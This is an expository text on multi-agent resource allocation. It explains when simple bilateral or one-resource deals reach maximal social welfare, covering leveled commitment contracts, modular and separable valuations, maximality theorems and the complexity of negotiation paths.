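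The agents are stuck even without that last detail, which looks artificial because people can usually ignore a thing they don't need. Suppose instead that an agent with several resources uses only the best one, so that agent 1 values $r_1$ and $r_2$ together at 5. If agent 1 bought $r_1$ and kept $r_2$, it would still gain only 1, and agent 3 would lose 4. Every bilateral deal would leave the total at 9 or less, so the agents stay at 12.

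Deals between two agents can get stuck even though money usually removes the need for a buyer and a seller to want each other's goods. The seller has to give up a resource before its replacement arrives, and until then loses more than the buyer gains.

### Almost every deal is indispensable somewhere

A modest extension, such as allowing deals with up to five agents, would not remove all the traps. Endriss and colleagues prove this with a theorem about deals that can't be split into two separate deals with no agent in common. For any such deal, there are valuations and a starting allocation from which agents who only make individually rational deals cannot reach the largest total welfare without making exactly that deal.

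The proof constructs valuations to fit a given deal, as the three-agent exchange illustrates. Each agent values a bundle at 1 if the bundle satisfies it and at 0 otherwise. Every agent is satisfied by the bundle it would hold after the exchange. Agents 2 and 3 are also satisfied by their initial bundles, but agent 1 is not. The exchange therefore raises the total value from 2 to 3.

Only the allocation after the exchange satisfies all three agents. Agent 1 is satisfied only by $r_1$. Agent 3 then can't keep its starting bundle, so it needs $r_3$. That means agent 2 can't keep its starting bundle either, so it needs $r_2$. Every other allocation has a total of 2 or less. From the starting allocation, only the full three-way exchange raises the total, so it is the only deal the agents will accept.

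The argument for $n$ agents has the same form. Pick one agent whose bundle changes and let only its new bundle satisfy it, while each of the others is satisfied with its old bundle or its new one. Total welfare is $n-1$ before the deal and $n$ after it. If some third allocation also satisfied everyone, each agent would hold its old or new bundle there. The deal could then be split into independent parts, with the agents holding new bundles moving first and the rest later. Since the deal can't be split this way, no such allocation exists.

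These valuations are all-or-nothing, which Endriss and colleagues describe as in some sense the simplest kind. The theorem also holds if valuations must be monotonic, meaning that an agent never loses value by receiving more. In that case, they value each bundle at the number of resources in it. A satisfying bundle gets a small bonus $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 on top, instead of the earlier value of 1. An extra resource adds 1 and can remove at most the bonus, so the agent's value always rises. Every allocation has the same number of resources, so totals differ only by the bonuses. With a bonus of ½, the three-way exchange raises the total from 4 to 4.5, and no other allocation exceeds 4.

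So whatever limit a system sets on the number of agents in a deal, some group of agents can get stuck. If deals can include up to 99 agents, a hundred agents can form a ring in which each holds the resource the next one wants, and their exchange can't be split into smaller acceptable deals. This is a worst case, though, with valuations chosen to cause trouble. It doesn't show how often real traders get stuck, and the loss can be tiny because the bonus can be arbitrarily small. Losses can be large in cases like the running example, where agent 2's value for the pair can be arbitrarily large.

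The condition about independent parts was missing from Sandholm's 1998 version and from the 2003 paper by Endriss and colleagues, who corrected it in 2006. They explain it with an example of four agents and two resources, in which agent 1 passes $r_1$ to agent 2 while agent 3 passes $r_2$ to agent 4. The two halves have no agent in common, so the surplus of the combined deal is the sum of their surpluses. If that sum is positive, at least one half has a positive surplus, and the agents can make that half by itself. If one half gains 5 and the other loses 2, making only the first gives a surplus of 5 instead of 3. The combined deal is therefore never necessary, so the theorem is false without the condition.

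The same reasoning limits how many agents a deal needs. Chevaleyre and colleagues point out that with two resources, deals among at most three agents always suffice, however many agents there are. Two resources can involve four agents only if they move between separate pairs, and then the deal splits into two separate deals. More generally, each resource that moves links two agents, so $m$ resources can connect at most $m+1$ agents. A buyer who needs one part from each of $m$ owners may need a single deal with all of them.

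Simple deals are enough if agents' valuations meet certain restrictions, the best known being that each resource adds the same value whatever else an agent holds. Agents whose valuations don't fit must either organise larger deals or accept a loss, which the theory has so far ruled out.

### Accepting a loss, with a way out

When the total is 11, agent 2 can still get both resources by buying them one after the other. If it buys $r_1$ for 5.5, it is 1.5 worse off, because it values $r_1$ alone at 4. Adding $r_2$ then raises the value of its bundle by 13, and agent 3 will sell $r_2$ for anything above 6. At a price of 9, agent 2 pays 14.5 in total for a pair it values at 17, so it gains 2.5 overall.

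A myopic agent refuses the first purchase, with some reason. Agent 3 may sell $r_2$ to somebody else before agent 2 can buy it. Or agent 3 may notice that agent 2 has already bought $r_1$ and ask for 12.5. Agent 2 would then do better to pay than to hold $r_1$ alone, but it would have spent 18 in total on a pair worth 17. If agent 2 expects to get $r_2$ for 9 or not at all, the first purchase is worth the risk only if the chance of getting $r_2$ is above 3/8.

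*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposes a type of contract that reduces such risks. The contract sets a penalty for each party in advance. Either party can withdraw at any time by paying its penalty to the other, without giving a reason or renegotiating. A very high penalty makes the contract binding in practice, and a penalty of zero means no commitment.

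Suppose agent 2 can pay 0.5 to withdraw from the purchase of $r_1$. If agent 3 won't sell $r_2$, agent 2 returns $r_1$, gets its 5.5 back and loses 0.5 instead of 1.5. The purchase is now worth the risk if the chance of getting $r_2$ for 9 is above 1/6. Agent 3 is also in a weaker position, because agent 2 will withdraw rather than pay more than 12 for $r_2$. Agent 1 gains 0.5 whether or not the sale stands.

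The agents could instead write the condition into the contract, so that agent 2 buys $r_1$ only if agent 3 sells $r_2$. With one condition this works well and is roughly equivalent to the three-way deal. But Sandholm and Lesser note that the parties often can't foresee every event that matters, and that the combinations of events quickly become too many to manage. Sometimes only one party can observe an event, and it may lie about it. A penalty avoids these problems because each agent decides for itself when withdrawing is worth the penalty.

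Allowing withdrawal can also make a contract possible between two parties who could not agree on a binding one. Say a company needs a delivery and is waiting for a second quote, which will be 40 or 120 with equal probability. The average is 80, so the company won't sign a binding contract for more than that. The only carrier available today can earn 90 from another job, so it won't sign for less than 90. A contract with a price of 100 that lets the company withdraw for a penalty of 10 would suit both. If the second quote is 40, the company withdraws and pays 50 including the penalty. Otherwise it pays 100, so its average cost is 75. As long as the other job stays open, the carrier gets 100 in both cases, either from the delivery or from the other job plus the penalty, so both are better off than without the contract.

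Agents who are free to withdraw from a contract will be strategic about when they do so. If the other party withdraws first, an agent is free and collects a penalty instead of paying one, so it may wait even when it has a better offer. The other party may be waiting for the same reason, so a contract can survive even though both would gain by ending it. Sandholm and Lesser prove in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* that contracts allowing withdrawal for a penalty keep their advantage over binding contracts even when agents behave this way.

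Withdrawal also helps agents who don't plan ahead. Suppose the total reached 11 because agent 2 sold $r_2$ to agent 3 for 4, with a penalty of 1 for withdrawing. Agent 1 then offers $r_1$ for 10. Agent 2 can take back $r_2$, refund the 4, pay the penalty and buy $r_1$. Its utility rises from 4 to 6, and the total rises from 11 to 17 without any three-way agreement. Agent 3 can't prevent the withdrawal, and its utility falls from 2 to 1, which is still more than the 0 it had before the first sale.

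### What the agents give up

When agents can make any deal with side payments, total welfare never falls and no agent is worse off after trading. Neither guarantee holds when agents can withdraw from a contract by paying a penalty. An agent that signs a losing contract and then withdraws pays the penalty and gains nothing. Total welfare can also fall, because the agent that withdraws may gain less than the other loses. For example, if a carrier pays a penalty of 5 to leave for a job paying 10 more, and the customer has to spend 20 more on a replacement, the carrier gains 5 and the customer loses 15.

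Trade is not guaranteed to stop when total welfare can fall, as it can with subsidised deals or in the trading networks of Finster and colleagues. Two agents might sign a contract, withdraw and sign again endlessly. A rule against renewing a cancelled contract is hard to enforce because the agents can write a new one with the same content.

Rising penalties are a better remedy, but it matters how they rise. Anderson and Sandholm (1998), in *Leveled commitment contracting among myopic individually rational agents*, found that penalties tied to a global clock prevent infinite loops, while penalties tied to a local clock may not. A local clock restarts with each contract, so the penalty for leaving a renewed contract is low again and the agents can keep looping. Under a global clock, penalties eventually exceed anything an agent could gain by switching. The contracts are then effectively binding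 and trade ends, but not necessarily at the highest total welfare. Sandholm and Lesser acknowledge that the parties' combined result can be arbitrarily far from the best, because a high enough penalty can keep them in a contract that both should leave.

So these contracts have to be justified by how they perform. In Anderson and Sandholm's simulations, protocols with penalties reached significantly better solutions than binding protocols of the same type, and the choice of penalty scheme made little difference. *Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* (2000) compares agents who look ahead with agents who don't, over sequences of many contracts. Penalties that were low but above zero worked best in every setting. The penalty level mattered less for agents who looked ahead. When penalties were low, self-interested myopic agents reached higher total welfare sooner than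 myopic agents trying to maximise it, which surprised the experimenters.

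## Preferences for which simple bilateral deals are enough

Agents can reach the highest total welfare by selling one resource at a time, without accepting losses, if each agent values every bundle at the sum of the values of its resources. In every trap so far, at least one agent valued some bundle at more or less than that sum.

### Valuations without synergies

A valuation $v$ is modular if, for any two bundles $B$ and $C$,

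$$v(B \cup C) = v(B) + v(C) - v(B \cap C)$$

The last term avoids counting shared resources twice. Take $B$ to be a bundle without some resource $r$, and $C$ to be $r$ alone. They share nothing, so adding $r$ raises the value of the bundle by $v(\{r\}) - v(\emptyset)$. Building up a bundle one resource at a time gives

$$v(B) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{r \in B} w(r), \qquad w(r) = v(\{r\}) - v(\emptyset)$$

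Each resource therefore adds a fixed amount $w(r)$ to an agent's utility, whatever else the agent holds. The amount can be negative, as with a broken fridge that the agent has to pay to have removed.

If the empty bundle is worth 0, a modular valuation is additive, meaning that the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of the resources in it. Agent 1 in the running example is additive, with values of 5, 3 and 8. An agent that values the empty bundle at 90, $r_1$ at 93, $r_2$ at 95 and the pair at 98 is modular but not additive. The 90 doesn't affect trade, because the agent has it whatever it buys or sells.

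Endriss and colleagues proved that if all valuations are additive, any sequence of individually rational one-resource deals eventually reaches the highest total. Chevaleyre and colleagues extended the result to modular valuations. Trade must end for the same reason as before. To see that it ends in the right place, write $h(r)$ for the agent that holds $r$ and $w_i(r)$ for what $r$ adds to agent $i$'s value. The total is then

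$$sw(A) = \sum_i v_i(\emptyset) + \sum_r w_{h(r)}(r)$$

The first sum never changes. The second has one term for each resource, which depends only on who holds that resource. If the total is below its maximum, at least one of these terms must be larger in an allocation that reaches the maximum. So some agent holds a resource $r$ that another agent values more. Selling $r$ to the other agent raises the total, and by the earlier lemma there is a price that suits both.

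For an example, take the running example without its synergies, so that agent 2 values the pair at 6 instead of 17, and agent 3 values it at 8 instead of 7:

| | $r_1$ | $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Agent 3 | 2 | 6 |

Suppose agent 3 holds $r_1$ and agent 2 holds $r_2$, so total welfare is 4. Agent 3 sells $r_1$ to agent 2 for 3, and agent 2 sells it on to agent 1 for 4.50. Agent 2 also sells $r_2$ to agent 1 for 2.50, and agent 1 sells it on to agent 3 for 4.50. These four sales raise total welfare to 6, 7, 8 and then 11. The agents could have made the sales of $r_1$ and $r_2$ in any order, or skipped the middlemen, and each resource would still have ended with the agent that values it most.

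This allocation, where bilateral trade got stuck before, is now the best one, because agent 2 no longer gets anything extra from holding both resources. Unlike agent 2 in the original example, agents without synergies also never buy back what they have sold, because every sale moves a resource to someone who values it more than any earlier owner did.

Without payments, an agent that values a painting at 4 won't give it to one that values it at 7. Chevaleyre and colleagues show that one-resource deals without payments still reach the highest total if, for each resource, all agents who like it give it the same value and all who dislike it give it the same negative value. Agents may also be indifferent to a resource, but they must then be willing to give it away. With payments, each agent can value each resource at any amount.

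### Synergies within small groups

Few people would value a left shoe and a right shoe separately, but the shoes don't affect what a saucepan is worth to them. Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues (2005), in *Negotiating over Small Bundles of Resources*, study preferences of this kind. They divide the resources into groups $G_1, \dots, G_q$ with at most $k$ resources each, and allow synergies only within a group. A valuation is additively $k$-separable if

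$$v(B) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{j=1}^{q} \left[v(B \cap G_j) - v(\emptyset)\right]$$

If all agents have such valuations with the same groups, any sequence of individually rational deals that each involve at most $k$ resources ends at an allocation with the highest total welfare. With $k = 1$, this is the theorem about modular valuations. If all resources form one group, every valuation qualifies, and the result becomes the general convergence theorem.

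The proof is like the one for single resources, but uses groups instead. The total is now a constant plus a subtotal for each group. If another allocation has a higher total, it must have a higher subtotal for at least one group. The agents can reassign that group's resources to match the better allocation and leave all other resources where they are. This moves at most $k$ resources and raises the total, so some payments make it acceptable to everyone involved.

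Separable valuations are also much easier to write down. Twenty resources form 1,048,576 bundles, and an unrestricted valuation may need a separate number for each. If the valuation is separable across ten pairs of resources, 31 numbers are enough, one for the empty bundle and three for each pair.

The number $k$ limits how many resources a deal moves, but it doesn't limit the deal to two agents. Suppose agent 3 holds $r_1$ and $r_2$, which it values at 11 as a pair and at nothing separately. Agent 1 values $r_1$ at 10 and has no use for $r_2$, and agent 2 values $r_2$ at 10 and has no use for $r_1$. Total welfare is 11, but it would be 20 if agent 1 had $r_1$ and agent 2 had $r_2$. If agent 3 sells to only one of them, it loses 11 and the buyer gains 10, so agent 3 has to sell to both at once, in a deal that moves two resources among three agents.

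The example comes from *Tractable Negotiation in Tree-structured Domains* (Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet, 2006), which studies valuations in which any two bundles with a synergy either don't overlap or are nested. It shows that agents with such valuations sometimes need more than deals that pass a whole bundle to a single buyer, since no single buyer would pay agent 3 enough for the pair. Using only those deals would have been convenient because there are few of them to check.

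The agents also need to have the same groups. Suppose agent 1 values $r_1$ and $r_2$ at 10 together and nothing separately, and $r_3$ at 2. Agent 2 values $r_2$ and $r_3$ at 10 together and nothing separately, and $r_1$ at 1. Each valuation splits into a pair and a single resource, but the pairs overlap in $r_2$. The total is 11 if agent 2 holds all three resources and 12 if agent 1 does. Every other allocation has a total of 10 or less, so to get from 11 to 12, agent 1 has to buy all three resources from agent 2 in one deal, although neither agent sees a synergy among more than two resources.

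### Why no larger class keeps the guarantee

Modular valuations exclude many preferences, so a designer may want to allow at least a few others without losing the guarantee. Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet (2005), in *On Maximal Classes of Utility Functions for Efficient One-to-One Negotiation*, proved that this is impossible for one-resource deals. Their later work extends the result to bilateral deals of any size. If the permitted valuations include all the modular ones and at least one other, there is a three-agent case in which bilateral trade cannot reach the highest total, even though only one agent has a non-modular valuation.

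An example with two resources shows how this happens:

| | $r_1$ only | $r_2$ only | $r_1$ and $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Agent 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Agent 2 holds $r_1$ and agent 3 holds $r_2$, so total welfare is 8, but it would be 9 if agent 1 held both. If either owner sells its resource to agent 1, the seller loses 4 in value and agent 1 gains 3. Deals between agents 2 and 3 leave the total at 8, because both value everything the same. No bilateral deal has a positive surplus, so trade stops at 8.

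Agent 2 doesn't buy $r_2$ from agent 3 for exactly 4, because neither would gain from the sale, even though agent 2 could then sell the pair to agent 1 for 8.50. The same problem arises without this tie. If agents 2 and 3 each valued the other's resource at 3.50, the first sale would lower total welfare to 7.50, and agent 1 still couldn't buy from one of them at a time.

The same construction works whenever two resources complement each other for agent 1. Let $d$ be how much more the pair adds for agent 1 than the two resources add separately, so $d = 3$ in the example. Agents 2 and 3 both value each resource at $d/3$ more than it adds on its own for agent 1. Selling one resource to agent 1 then lowers the total by $d/3$, while selling both at once raises it by $d/3$.

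If the resources partly duplicate each other, $d$ is negative and negotiation can get stuck in a different way. Suppose agent 1 values either resource, or both together, at 6. Agent 2 values only $r_1$, at 2, and agent 3 values only $r_2$, at 3. At the start, agent 2 holds $r_1$ and agent 1 holds $r_2$, for a total of 8. If agent 1 took $r_1$ and passed $r_2$ to agent 3, the total would be 9. But agent 1 gains nothing from buying $r_1$ while it still has $r_2$, and it loses 6 if it sells $r_2$ first. Agents 1 and 2 can't gain from a swap, because agent 2 has no use for $r_2$.

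For other negative values of $d$, agent 2 values $r_1$ at $2|d|/3$ less than $r_1$ adds on its own for agent 1, and agent 3 values $r_2$ at $|d|/2$ less than $r_2$ adds on its own for agent 1. Agent 2 must also dislike $r_2$, and agent 3 must dislike $r_1$, enough never to accept it. The published proof includes this dislike only for agent 3, which leaves a gap when $r_2$ adds little for agent 1, because agents 1 and 2 could then raise the total by swapping resources.

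Even with more than two resources, a non-modular valuation has two, $r_1$ and $r_2$, whose values interact when the agent also holds some particular bundle. The construction gives agent 1 that bundle and makes its contents very unattractive to the others. Agent 2 gets the remaining resources, apart from $r_1$ and $r_2$, and values them far more than anyone would pay. None of these resources ever changes hands, so only $r_1$ and $r_2$ are left to negotiate over.

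With the same valuations, one-resource deals can fail to reach the highest total even without agent 3. If agent 2 holds both resources in the table above, the total is 8. Selling one to agent 1 lowers it to 7, although selling both would raise it to 9.

The theorem is compatible with the result about separable valuations, because two-resource deals can involve three agents. Deals over two resources always suffice for separable valuations with pairs, which include all the modular valuations and many others. Modular valuations are therefore no longer the limit once agents can make every deal with up to three participants. Chevaleyre and colleagues call their result for bilateral deals "both sobering and surprising", because modular preferences are so restrictive and unlimited exchange between two agents seems so powerful.

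### Simple deals can work without modularity

The maximality theorem shows that some trap exists for every non-modular valuation, but particular groups of agents may never face one. Suppose there are two agents and two resources, and each agent values either resource alone at 10 and the two together at 0, perhaps because they have no room for both. If one agent holds both resources, total welfare is 0, and selling either one raises it to 20. If each agent holds one, the total is already 20, which is the maximum. One-resource deals therefore always reach the best allocation, although neither valuation is modular.

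Chevaleyre and colleagues therefore also looked for a condition on individual valuations that would be both sufficient and necessary. If every agent met it, one-resource deals would always be enough, and if any agent failed to meet it, they would not be. They proved that no such condition exists, using two valuations:

| | nothing | $r_1$ only | $r_2$ only | $r_1$ and $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
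| Additive | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Any one will do | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If two agents both have the additive valuation, one-resource deals are enough by the convergence theorem. They are also enough if both agents have the other valuation, because an agent with two resources will sell one to an agent with none. The condition would therefore have to admit both valuations, so one-resource deals would also have to be enough for a pair with one of each.

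One-resource deals are not enough when these two kinds of valuation are mixed. Suppose the additive agent holds $r_1$ and the other agent holds $r_2$, for a total value of 6. If the additive agent sells $r_1$, it loses 1 and the buyer gains nothing. If the other agent sells $r_2$, it loses 5 and the additive agent gains 2. Only a swap increases the total, because it raises the additive agent's value from 1 to 2 and leaves the other agent's value unchanged. One-resource deals are enough when all agents have the same one of these two kinds of valuation, so whether they suffice depends on the combination of valuations.

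Modular valuations are a maximal class. Chevaleyre and colleagues suspect that there are others, but had not found an interesting example. One-resource deals also suffice for agents who value every non-empty bundle at the same amount, though this class is not very useful.

A similar result holds in markets without money. Beynier, Maudet and colleagues (2019), in *Swap Dynamics in Single-Peaked Housing Markets*, study agents who each own exactly one resource and swap in pairs when both gain. They assume single-peaked preferences, meaning that the resources have a common order, such as houses by distance from the metro, and each agent likes a resource less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. When no more such swaps are possible, the allocation is always Pareto optimal.

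The reason is clearest when three agents could all gain by passing their houses round in a ring, but no two could both gain by swapping. Each agent prefers one neighbour's house to its own and its own to the other neighbour's, so each house is somebody's last choice. This can't happen with single-peaked preferences, because nobody ranks the middle house last. In the earlier example of three agents who had to move at once, each resource was one agent's last choice.

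This class is also maximal. If all the single-peaked preferences for a given order are allowed, allowing even one more can make swaps stop before they reach a Pareto optimal allocation. But single-peaked preferences aren't necessary. Beynier and colleagues give an example of three agents whose preferences fit no common order, yet swaps always reach a Pareto optimal allocation.

### How much one-resource deals can lose

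One-resource deals can stop short of the best allocation, but the loss is limited if additional resources bring diminishing returns. A valuation is submodular if a resource never adds more value to a larger bundle than to a smaller one contained in it. Babaioff, Dobzinski and Oren (2018), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Endowment Effect*, note that if all valuations are submodular and no sale of a single resource can raise total welfare, it is at least half of the maximum. They assume that holding nothing is worth 0 and that extra resources never lower an agent's value.

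The argument is short. Let $A$ be the allocation where trade has stopped and $A^*$ the best one, and let $c(r)$ be what the holder of $r$ would lose by giving it up. Since no sale helps, nobody else would gain more than $c(r)$ by adding $r$ to their bundle. With diminishing returns, adding several resources at once gains at most the sum of these amounts. So for every agent $i$,

$$v_i(A^*) \le v_i(A) + \sum_{r} c(r)$$

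where the sum covers the resources that agent $i$ holds in $A^*$ but not in $A$. Adding this up over all agents counts each resource at most once, so $sw(A^*)$ is at most $sw(A)$ plus the sum of $c(r)$ over all resources. With diminishing returns, the losses $c(r)$ for the resources in an agent's bundle add up to at most the value of that bundle. The second sum is therefore also at most $sw(A)$, and $sw(A^*)$ is at most twice $sw(A)$.

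The loss can be that large. Suppose two agents can each use only one resource. Agent 1 values $r_1$ at 1 and $r_2$ at 2, agent 2 values $r_1$ at 2 and $r_2$ at 1, and each starts with the resource it likes less. The total is 2. If one agent sells its resource to the other, the seller loses 1 and the buyer gains 1, so no sale goes ahead. A swap would raise the total to 4.

For resources that complement each other, there is no such limit, as the running example showed.

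Prices can help where one-resource deals fail. In the mixed pair above, suppose each resource costs 1.50. The additive agent then wants only $r_2$, and the other agent wants one resource and doesn't mind which, so both can have what they want and the total is 7. Babaioff and colleagues note that such prices always exist if the valuations are gross substitutes, which roughly means that a higher price for one resource never makes an agent want less of another. This class includes additive valuations and those of agents who want any one resource, and it is maximal in a formal sense. But somebody has to find the prices first, whereas agents who trade one resource at a time only need to compare their own values.

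### What a system designer can conclude

A system that allows only one-resource deals can guarantee the highest total welfare if the agents' preferences have no synergies. Chevaleyre and colleagues conclude that such a system may be inappropriate for myopic agents with very rich preferences. A designer who also builds the agents can partly choose what preferences they have, because a program that values each resource separately may approximate its owner's interests well enough.

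If synergies occur only within known groups of resources, the system should let agents rearrange a whole group in one deal, with as many participants as that takes. Tying each group together and selling it as a single resource would make the valuations modular, so one-resource deals would find the best way to allocate whole groups, but agents could no longer split a group. In the example where agent 3 values the pair at 11 and the other two agents want one resource each, tying the resources together would leave the total at 11 instead of 20.

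Supporting every bilateral deal takes a much richer protocol, and with three or more agents it doesn't guarantee maximum total welfare for any class of preferences that extends the modular one. It may still be worthwhile because it allows many improvements that one-resource deals don't, including the swap that doubles total welfare in the example above.

A designer who knows all the agents' valuations could check directly whether simple deals will be enough for these agents. This avoids ruling out harmless combinations, such as the two agents who each want one resource, but the check is computationally intractable for many ways of describing valuations.

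## How many deals it takes and how hard they are to find

A designer who can't check whether simple deals will be enough might still allow them and see how far the agents get before time runs out. Ulle Endriss and Nicolas Maudet, who worked on both the 2003 and 2006 papers, divide the work of negotiating into four parts: the number of deals, the number of messages needed to agree on each deal, how expressive those messages must be, and how much reasoning each agent must do before sending one.

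One-resource deals keep the last three of these low. In a simple protocol that Dunne describes, an agent offers to buy or sell a named resource at a named price, and the other agent accepts or rejects. A three-way exchange needs a language in which agents can state who gives what to whom and who pays how much, and all three agents have to consent.

Agents also have fewer deals to consider if each deal can move only one resource. With ten agents and twenty resources, each resource can go to nine other agents, so there are 180 possible one-resource deals at any time. There are 675 possible bilateral deals if each agent holds two resources, and more than nine million if one agent holds all twenty. If any deal is allowed, there are $10^{20} - 1$. But limiting the kind of deal can greatly increase the number of deals the agents need.

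### The shortest and longest routes

Agents who can make any deal need only one to reach the highest total welfare, if they find the right one. Since they never return to an earlier allocation, in the worst case they pass through every possible allocation, which takes $n^m - 1$ deals with $n$ agents and $m$ resources.

The number of deals can come close to the worst case even with very simple valuations. Suppose agent 2 holds all the resources but values none of them. Agent 1 values $r_1$ at 1, $r_2$ at 2, $r_3$ at 4 and so on, doubling each time, and values a bundle at the sum of its parts. Every bundle is then worth a different whole number to agent 1, so the total can rise by 1 at a time. For example, when agent 1 holds $r_1$ and $r_2$, worth 3, it can exchange both for $r_3$, worth 4, and pay agent 2 half a unit. With twenty resources, the agents could make 1,048,575 such deals before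 agent 1 holds everything, although a single sale of all twenty would have the same result.

If these two agents can only make one-resource deals, agent 1 never gives anything back, and they finish after exactly twenty sales. Endriss and Maudet give general bounds for additive valuations, which have no synergies. Agents with such valuations never buy back what they have sold, so each resource moves at most $n-1$ times, and there are at most $m(n-1)$ deals. If every resource goes straight to the agent that values it most, it moves at most once, so $m$ deals are enough.

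In the earlier example without synergies, three agents traded two resources through middlemen and reached the upper bound of $2 \times 2 = 4$ sales, when two direct sales would have been enough. Ten agents with twenty resources need at most 20 deals if they choose well and make at most 180 if they choose badly.

### Long detours

These bounds don't hold when there are synergies. One-resource deals may then fail to reach the best allocation, or may need an extremely long sequence to reach it. Dunne shows this with two agents and four resources. Agent 2 starts with everything, and total welfare is 1. The best allocation gives $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_4$ to agent 1, and total welfare is 8.

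| Deal | Agent 1 then holds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing | 1 |
| Agent 1 buys $r_1$ | $r_1$ | 2 |
| Agent 1 buys $r_3$ | $r_1$, $r_3$ | 3 |
| Agent 1 buys $r_2$ | $r_1$, $r_2$, $r_3$ | 4 |
| Agent 1 sells $r_1$ | $r_2$, $r_3$ | 5 |
| Agent 1 buys $r_4$ | $r_2$, $r_3$, $r_4$ | 6 |
| Agent 1 sells $r_3$ | $r_2$, $r_4$ | 7 |
| Agent 1 buys $r_1$ again | $r_1$, $r_2$, $r_4$ | 8 |

The other eight allocations all have a total of 0. Agent 1 needs only three purchases, but after it buys $r_1$, buying $r_2$ or $r_4$ would reduce the total from 2 to 0, so no price would suit both agents. The seven-deal route is the only one, so it is also the shortest.

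The route has no shortcuts because any two allocations on it that aren't neighbours differ in who holds at least two resources, so no one-resource deal can jump ahead. Coding theorists have studied such paths since the 1950s under the name "snake in the box", and they know that the paths can be very long. From their results, Dunne derives that with $m \ge 7$ resources there are cases in which the shortest route has at least

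$$\frac{77}{256}\, 2^m - 2$$

deals. For twenty resources this is 315,390 deals, so on average each resource changes hands almost 16,000 times. Agents who accepted temporary losses could reach the same allocation with at most twenty transfers.

The valuations behind this are peculiar, since in the four-resource example agent 2 values all four resources together at 0 but the bundle without $r_1$ at 1. Dunne therefore also looks at monotonic valuations, which rule this out. He gives every resource a twin, and agent 1 holds exactly one of each pair, except in the middle of an exchange, when it has received one twin and not yet returned the other. All the bundles on the route are then almost the same size. Monotonicity only restricts how a bundle's value compares with the values of bundles that contain it, so it leaves nearly all the freedom needed to mark out a single route.

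The twins halve the exponent, and for an even number $m \geq 14$ of resources the bound becomes $\frac{77}{128}\, 2^{m/2} - 3$. With twenty resources the agents need at least 613 deals, and with forty at least 630,781.

Dunne calls these valuations highly artificial and leaves open how long the average route is. If the total can take only $K$ different values, no route has more than $K - 1$ deals, because each deal has to raise the total. For example, if ten agents all value their bundles at whole numbers from 0 to 100, the total lies between 0 and 1,000, and they can make at most 1,000 deals.

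A fee on every deal also shortens trading by preventing deals with a small surplus. In the example where the total rises by 1 at a time to 1,048,575, a fee of 1,000 would limit the agents to at most 1,047 deals, and they would lose less than 0.1% of the maximum. So when each deal takes time and effort, a fee can be worthwhile even if it prevents some useful trades.

### One participant fewer

Long detours also occur in systems that allow larger deals. Dunne proves that there are cases in which $k$ agents can reach an allocation in a single deal, but need at least

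$$2^{\lfloor 2m/k(k-1) \rfloor} - 1$$

deals if at most $k-1$ agents can take part in each. If at most $k-2$ can take part, they can't reach it at all through deals that each raise the total. For instance, four agents with sixty resources might need one four-way deal or at least 1,023 three-way deals, and no sequence of bilateral deals would work.

To construct such a case, Dunne gives each pair of agents its own set of resources, which only those two exchange. With four agents and sixty resources, each of the six pairs has a set of ten. Each deal involves three agents, and one resource moves between each pair of them. The agents take turns sitting out and gradually work through the possible ways to divide each set. Each agent puts a huge negative value on any bundle that doesn't occur in this sequence. Two agents can't advance the sequence by themselves because each would also have to exchange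 a resource with the third agent to get an acceptable bundle.

The same result holds for monotonic valuations if the number of resources is doubled. A designer who raises the limit on participants by one can therefore sometimes replace a thousand deals with one, although that deal may be much harder to find and agree on.

### Questions with no quick answer

Finding the best allocation is hard even for a computer that knows all the valuations. The problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a quick method. "Quickly" here means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

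Deciding whether a given allocation already has the highest total welfare is also intractable, and Dunne notes that monotonic valuations don't make this any easier. Agents who have stopped trading therefore generally can't tell whether they have reached the maximum or just failed to find the next deal.

Suppose an agent has found a better allocation and wants to reach it by proposing one-resource deals to a partner who accepts only immediate gains. Deciding whether a suitable sequence of deals exists was already known to be NP-hard, even with two agents and monotonic valuations. Many NP-hard problems at least have solutions that are quick to check, but here the solution may be a list of 315,390 deals.

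Dunne and Chevaleyre proved in *Negotiation Can be as Hard as Planning* that the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. Classical planning problems in artificial intelligence, where a program has to find a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, are similarly hard. Most computer scientists think PSPACE-complete problems are harder than finding the best allocation, so it may be easier to find that allocation than to work out whether simple deals can lead the agents to it.

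The problem stays PSPACE-complete if the agent has no particular target and only asks whether some sequence of one-resource deals leads from the present allocation to the highest total. It is easier to decide whether one-resource deals always reach the highest total, whatever the starting point and the order of the deals. They don't if there is an allocation that isn't the best but from which no one-resource deal raises the total. With ten agents and twenty resources, anyone can confirm that an allocation is of this kind by checking 180 deals and comparing its total with that of a better allocation, without tracing a sequence of deals.

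Finding such a trap is still intractable, and Dunne and Chevaleyre show why with an example that encodes a logical formula with three variables in the agents' valuations. Each variable has two resources, one that stands for "true" and one for "false". Agent 2 values each of the six resources at 1, and agent 1 values each at 2. However, if agent 1 holds exactly three resources, one for each variable, and these settings make the formula true, it values the bundle at 7 instead of 6.

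If no setting of the variables makes the formula true, the exception never applies, and agent 2 sells all its resources one at a time until the total reaches 12. If some setting does, agent 1 may come to hold the matching bundle, and the total is then $7 + 3 = 10$. A fourth resource would raise agent 1's value only from 7 to 8, and agent 2 would lose 1 by selling it, so there is no surplus and trade stops. To find out whether trade can get stuck, the designer therefore has to determine whether the formula can be true, which is easy with three variables but intractable in general.

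All these results depend on how the valuations are written down. Dunne and Chevaleyre assume that each valuation is a short computer program without loops. Chevaleyre and colleagues show that the designer's problem is also intractable for most other compact ways to write valuations. These include lists of weighted logical conditions, such as "add 5 if the agent has $r_1$ but not $r_2$", and lists of bonuses and deductions for small groups of resources. The problem is intractable even when those groups are pairs.

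The proof doesn't cover languages that list the value of each bundle separately. The check can be quick relative to the length of such a list, but only because the list is so long.

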